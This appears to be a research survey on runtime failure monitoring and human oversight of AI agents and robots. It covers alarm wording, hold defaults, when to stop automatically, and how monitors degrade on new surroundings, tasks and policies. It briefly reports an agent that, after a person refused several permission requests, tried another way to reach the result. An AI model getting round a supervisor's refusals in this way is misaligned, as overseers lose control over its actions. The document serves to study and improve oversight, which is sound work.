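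One such trial in Thailand assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients with the alert received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. After three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the alert made treatment faster, but showing an effect on deaths takes many more patients. A trial would need roughly 1,900 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 17.6% to 14.3%, about the size of the TREWS difference. It would need more if it randomised whole wards.

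*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 analysis that combined earlier studies, found lower mortality with automated sepsis alerts overall, but a weaker effect in intensive care than in emergency departments and general wards. It suggests this is because intensive care units already monitor patients closely. If so, alarms help most where people would otherwise notice the problem too late or not at all.

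### What a supervisor needs from the alarm

For the agent that was about to buy a share instead of adding it to a watchlist, a usable alarm might read: "The agent is about to buy one share, but you asked for a watchlist entry. Nobody can delete an order once it is placed. About one in four alarms like this is correct. The order is on hold and will be dropped at 15:30 unless you approve it."

The risk given in the alarm is the share of similar alarms that were correct, because a raw score of 0.8 could correspond to very different chances of failure depending on how rare failures are. A supervisor who expects three in four alarms to be false is also less likely to lose trust after the first false alarm.

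The reason has to describe what will happen, in terms the supervisor can check. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the approval request did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Many requests show only a command. A command that runs a program called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows anything the program contains. Given how the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* chose their tests, it would also help to name the check that would settle the matter. The wording should not push the supervisor towards an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described each action in its experiments without recommending approval.

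The countdown shown to a supervisor should end early enough for an automatic response to finish before the point of no return. If a robot will pass that point in ten seconds and needs two seconds to put down its load, the supervisor has eight seconds to answer before the robot has to start putting it down on its own. Since the point of no return is usually an estimate, the countdown should use the early end of the plausible range. For software, it may be enough to show whether anyone can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing this in permission requests and asking for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

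The message also needs a default action in case nobody answers. Silence should not count as approval of an irreversible action, because the supervisor may be asleep or dealing with another alarm. The safe default for the share order is not to place it. A robot can put down its load if there is somewhere to put it. An unanswered sepsis alert should go to another nurse or doctor.

### When to stop without asking

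If a person typically needs longer to respond than the alarm allows, the failure will usually happen before they answer, so there is a clear case for stopping automatically. The catheter alarms came about three seconds before the recorded failure, and a coding agent can finish a turn in 20 seconds while its supervisor needs five minutes to respond. Training and clearer alarms can shorten the human response, but not to a fraction of a second.

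Automatic stopping has its own drawbacks. Without a person to dismiss false alarms, each one interrupts a run, and some of those runs would have succeeded. Stopping may also be dangerous in itself, as when a car stops in a motorway lane. Frequent stops give users a reason to switch them off, as many did with approval requests. An agent also may not treat a stop as final. After one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent tried another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

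Where a pause is possible, most of these objections apply less to holding a single action than to ending the whole run. A pause also means the supervisor no longer has to respond before the agent would have reached the point of no return. But the hold has to cover other routes to the same result.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes matching the level of monitoring to the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools, keeps memories between sessions and plans over many steps needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure. When the monitor detects a failure, it either halts the agent or passes the case to a person.

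The stakes and reversibility can differ for the same task. Partnership on AI lists scheduling as low-stakes but sending communications as irreversible, and an agent that schedules a meeting may do both. One way to apply the framework is to set a different default for each combination:

| | Someone can reverse the action | Nobody can reverse the action |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Continue and record the alarm | Hold briefly, then continue if nobody objects |
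| High stakes | Save a copy, alert a person and pause if nobody answers | Hold until a person approves |

Low-stakes irreversible actions are an exception to the rule that silence isn't approval. An agent can reasonably send a meeting invitation without approval, because asking about every invitation would soon teach the supervisor to approve requests without reading them. An agent that can take many kinds of action should have stricter defaults, since a harmless-looking step may lead to a harmful one that the monitor did not foresee.

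The framework doesn't include the time the supervisor needs to respond, which should determine whether to halt the agent or ask a person. A hospital with six hours' warning might safely ask a nurse about a high-stakes decision, while a robot with one second's warning has to stop itself even if only a cheap load is at risk. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people it is meant to help. Even so, Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that restricting what an agent may do is not a substitute for monitoring, because restrictions work only against failures that somebody predicted.

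## Failures unlike those in the training data

A learned monitor detects failures that resemble those in its training data, and its threshold fits the scores that runs produced when it was set. A monitor that did well in tests can therefore fail in new environments, on new tasks or after an update to the agent. Its training data may also contain no examples of the rarest failures.

Suppose the score in failing runs climbs by 0.02 per step and triggers the alarm at 0.7, eight steps before the point of no return. If dimmer lighting lowers every score by 0.2, the alarm comes ten steps later, two steps after the point of no return. If it raises every score by 0.2 instead, the alarm comes ten steps earlier, but it also sounds in every successful run that used to peak between 0.5 and 0.7. The AUROC is the same in all three cases, because an equal shift doesn't change how the runs rank.

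### New surroundings

Mahato and Ren altered OpenVLA's camera images without changing the simulated scene. With a black rectangle over part of the image, the robot succeeded in 17 of 100 runs, compared with 57 when the image was clear. They trained a probe on OpenVLA's internal activations in runs with the rectangle, to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. The probe had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed runs with the same rectangle and starting positions as the training runs. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when they shifted the image instead of covering part of it.

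A cruder score, based only on the average difference between the activations of failed and successful runs, fell much less, from 0.654 to 0.635. Most of the trained probe's advantage therefore depended on the rectangle or on the repeated starting positions. With a ranking as weak as 0.689, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on ordinary steps will miss many of the steps before a failure, so the first warning comes late in the 20-step window or not at all.

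They report no failures in 100 runs with altered colours, which is hard to explain because 43 of the 100 runs with clear images failed. All the runs used a single random seed, so the exact success rates deserve little weight.

Scores can also shift upwards, as with the catheter robot, whose predicted risk rose even in successful physical runs.

### Warning without examples of failure

Nobody can collect examples of every failure that new surroundings might cause, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain at the same time.

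FIPER measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns the policy's internal summary of an observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful runs. It does this well for observations similar to those and badly for unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses its error as a novelty score.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of plans from the policy at the same moment, each covering the next several actions. It then calculates the entropy of the planned positions, which is high when they scatter widely and low when they fall into a few tight groups. Variance would be misleading when, for example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because its plans differ a lot even though they form two clear groups and either route works.

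FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps and compares each total with its own threshold. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal calibration on successful runs. Either score alone gives too many false alarms. A policy can often handle a block of an unfamiliar size, so novelty doesn't imply failure. Uncertainty also rises briefly in successful runs, partly because the human demonstrations that the policy learned from vary.

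Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, the robot sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks, or pushed a T-shaped object into place. Physical robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. To provoke failures, the researchers varied conditions such as block size, the chair's position and the rope's twist. They calibrated the monitor on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each physical one.

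FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, ranging from 66% on the sorting task to 96% on the chair task. In the failures it caught, the alarm came on average 30% of the way through the time limit. The most accurate earlier method averaged 69%, and its alarms came on average 35% of the way through. The next table shows how much the results depend on the alarm rule.

| Alarm requires | Type of threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average time of alarm, share of time limit |
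|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Separate limit at each moment | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals | Conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal | Constant conformal limit | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal | Separate limit at each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The headline figures come from the version in the first row. Its false-alarm rate is 35%, far above the nominal 1 to 10%, because limits set separately for each moment don't control false alarms over a whole run. The conformal band's guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, and many test runs took place in altered conditions. Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and window length that gave the best results across the same five tasks, so the headline figures probably overstate performance a little.

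An alarm that requires both signals can miss a failure when the robot's planned actions are wrong but vary little. Mahato and Ren measured how much OpenVLA's planned action varied under small changes to the image, and found that this variation identified the steps before a failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.496). This may be why FIPER's alarms came so late on OpenVLA in the *ReAP* experiments. But those experiments may also be unfair to FIPER, because OpenVLA plans one action at a time and normally takes the most likely one, so *ReAP* had to construct the alternative plans artificially.

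### New tasks

A robot that follows written instructions will receive some that were absent from its monitor's training data. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that when such a robot fails, its internal features tend to move into the same region whatever the task. They trained small networks to recognise this from the policy's last-layer features, with only each run's final outcome as a label. On LIBERO-10, they trained the networks on seven tasks and tested them on the other three.

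Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the two versions of SAFE had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.78 and 0.77 on new ones. The drop varied by policy. With one version, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.80 for π0-FAST but stayed at 0.73 for OpenVLA.

These figures use the highest score in the whole run, including the part after the failure became obvious. One version of SAFE adds a positive number to its score at every step, so the score can only rise, and a failed run may score higher just because it lasts longer. Gu and colleagues marked by hand when each failure happened or intervention was needed, and found that SAFE can reach high accuracy early in a run, possibly before that moment.

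Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, repeated the comparison using only the first quarter of each run. Their monitor, ActProbe, uses the size of the planned movements, how much each new plan contradicts the previous one, the elapsed time and a written description of the task. It does not use the policy's internal features. The table gives AUROCs for ActProbe and one version of SAFE.

| Policy and simulator | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | ActProbe, familiar tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
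|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.801 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.738 |

For π0 on LIBERO, the original SAFE paper reported an AUROC of about 0.73 over the whole run on both familiar and new tasks. A second team measured AUROC in the first quarter of the run and found 0.77 on familiar tasks but 0.59 on new ones. The two teams used different runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a new task can remove most of the early signal while leaving the late signal intact. A test that counts detections at any time would then show little decline, even though the overseer had lost most of the lead time.

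ActProbe's performance drops less on new tasks, probably because a hesitant or jerky movement looks similar whatever the robot is handling. However, it needs the right task description. Substituting the description of an unrelated task reduced its AUROC on opening doors and drawers from 0.83 to 0.49.

Setting a new threshold for a new task isn't enough to restore a monitor's accuracy. *ReAP* kept three LIBERO tasks out of training but set the thresholds on runs of those tasks. Across six monitors, balanced accuracy on the new tasks was 59 to 68%. ReAP's own monitor reached 68%, compared with 77% in the main test on familiar tasks.

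Task difficulty can inflate the AUROC on new tasks too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor for coding agents that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen tasks using only properties of the task, before the agent had done anything.

### A changed policy

Developers update agents often, and each update can change how the agent fails. Monitors like SAFE, which read the policy's internal features, are the most vulnerable to these updates because retraining the policy can change what those features represent. Moving such a monitor to a different policy may require retraining the monitor, since policies can differ in how many features they supply. In the *ReAP* experiments, OpenVLA supplied 4,096 features and π0 supplied 1,024.

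Monitors that use only camera images and planned actions can work on policies they were not trained on, though less accurately. A *ReAP* monitor trained on OpenVLA had a balanced accuracy of 82% on π0, compared with 87% for one trained on π0. A monitor trained on π0 had a balanced accuracy of 68% on OpenVLA, compared with 77% for one trained on OpenVLA. ActProbe, trained on GR00T and applied to π0.5, had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.70 in the first quarter of the run, depending on the type of task.

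Failures are harder still to predict when several things change at once. Huang and colleagues took ActProbe from simulation to a physical humanoid robot with two new picking tasks. It correctly raised an alarm in a failed run, or raised none in a successful run, in 11 of 24 runs, compared with five for SAFE. But a fixed rule would have done better than either, because at least 12 of the runs must have had the same outcome, and either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been right in all of those.

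A predictor's errors on unfamiliar language-model agents can be concentrated in particular models. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a predictor that stops a coding run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. The data covered 4,989 runs by ten models on the same 500 tasks, and every test used models that the predictor had not been trained on. Most pairs of models showed similar errors. However, the predictor's confidence in success was about 14 percentage points too high for GPT-5 mini, and its confidence in failure was about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6. At a stated confidence of 95%, an 11-point error means that about one in six runs stopped as failures would have succeeded.

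Cao could not reproduce these two errors on TerminalBench, where the predictor made no decisions in one of the two cases. The errors may therefore depend on the benchmark as well as the model, and an average over many models would hide them. *Automata from Agent Traces* also reports only moderate transfer between four language models doing the same customer-service tasks, partly because each model fails in some ways that the others don't.

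A new policy can also move the point of no return, as retraining did in FailPoint-X. If the point moves later, an alarm tuned to the old policy would go off in runs that the new policy could finish unaided. If an update makes the agent worse at recovering, the same alarm could come too late, with no change in its score.

### When interventions hide the outcome

Once people act on the monitor's alarms, recent runs no longer show what would have happened without them. This complicates retraining the monitor on those runs, which would otherwise seem the obvious remedy for all these changes.

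Suppose a warehouse robot makes 10,000 runs and grips the box by a corner in 200 of them. Without intervention, it would drop 160 of those boxes. A monitor detects the bad grip and alerts an operator, who steps in every time, and only 16 boxes fall. In the records of these runs, corner grips fail 8% of the time, not 80%. A monitor retrained on these records, with an alarm threshold of 50%, stops warning about corner grips, and the robot drops 160 boxes in the next 10,000 runs. Retraining on those runs would bring the alarm back, and the cycle would repeat.

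If the operator ends the flagged runs instead, those runs have no outcome to learn from. Leaving them out of the training data removes every example of a corner grip.

Hospitals have the same problem, because doctors treat the patients who look most ill. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) point out in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* that a score trained on outcomes then depends on how the hospital treated its patients, and fails when treatment habits change. They instead trained a sepsis score to rank patients' states by severity and to change smoothly over time. It outperformed the standard clinical scores, including at detecting complications early.

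Another remedy, from *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), is to withhold the score for a randomly chosen group. In the warehouse, the system could hide a random 10% of the alarms from the operator. Of 20 corner grips left alone, about 16 would end in a dropped box. For retraining, engineers would discard the 180 runs in which the operator stepped in and count each of the other 20 ten times, which restores the estimate of 80%. With only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, but even the low end is high enough to keep the alarm. Hiding the alarms would lead to about 14 extra dropped boxes. It would also let engineers measure the effect of the operator's help, which cuts the failure rate from 80% to 8%.

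In a hospital, patients in the withheld group can still receive every treatment, but their doctors don't see the score, so the patients lose any benefit it provides. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that such groups are generally necessary, partly because medical care also changes for other reasons, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable.

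That harm is acceptable when the agent might drop a box, but not when it might delete the only copy of a company's records. Limiting the experiment to low-stakes alarms avoids serious harm, but then the data cover only low-stakes failures, and the warning signs before a deletion may be quite different. With software, an overseer can sometimes block the action on the real system and let the run continue in an isolated copy. A physical robot has no such copy, so somebody has to judge what the blocked action would have done, and nobody can check that judgement.

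### Failures too rare to have examples

If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Collecting 30 examples would take about 300,000 runs. A monitor trained without examples has not learned to give a high score to the events that lead up to the failure. It may raise an alarm only when those events happen to resemble a more common problem, and nobody can measure its lead time without an example of the failure.

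Even with a few examples of failure to learn from, a monitor's performance remains very uncertain. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes physical-robot monitors that learned from at most 11 failures on one task and 14 on another. The AUROC was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, so the monitor could be anywhere from mediocre to perfect.

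Near misses are much more common than disasters and can supply some of the missing examples. A robot that nearly tips a pan of hot oil shows many of the signs that come before a spill. Developers often discard this information because they label runs only by their final outcome. Mahato and Ren's software, for instance, recorded dropped objects and stalled movements but deleted those records whenever the run later succeeded.

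A monitor trained on near misses can learn to recognise danger while recovery is still possible. But the robot recovered in every near miss, so the records contain no data from past the point of no return. They can't show how much further a pan could have tipped before spilling, or how long an overseer would have had to intervene. Failures that happen in a single step, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, may have no near misses.

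In simulation, researchers can let an irreversible failure such as spilling oil happen repeatedly, and restart each run to find its point of no return. They can also generate failures automatically. *ReAP* reports that Guardian's developers did this to train a model that recognises and explains robot errors. A monitor trained in simulation still has to work with real cameras and materials, and ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 runs, which suggests how much can go wrong in the move from simulation.

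Rare failures can take a long time to occur by chance, even in simulation. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) speeds up the search by concentrating on situations where failure is likely. The method learns to identify these situations from related agents that are less robust and so fail more often. In tests on a simulated humanoid and simulated driving, it found failures and estimated their frequency in minutes to hours instead of days.

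Concentrating test runs on dangerous situations would exaggerate the failure rate, so the calculation gives each of those runs less weight. Suppose 1% of starting situations are dangerous, and the agent fails in 1% of runs from those and never from the others. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000. If researchers start half of their runs from dangerous situations, they see a failure about once in 200 runs. Dangerous situations are then 50 times as common as in normal use, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure, and the estimate is again one in 10,000.

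The method finds the failures of a strong agent only if weaker agents fail in similar situations. A strong agent may also fail in ways that weaker agents don't, for example because it attempts things they never tried. If the search rarely samples the situations that cause these failures, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. If the simulator leaves out a situation, such as a child reaching for the pan, no number of runs will reveal how the robot behaves in it.
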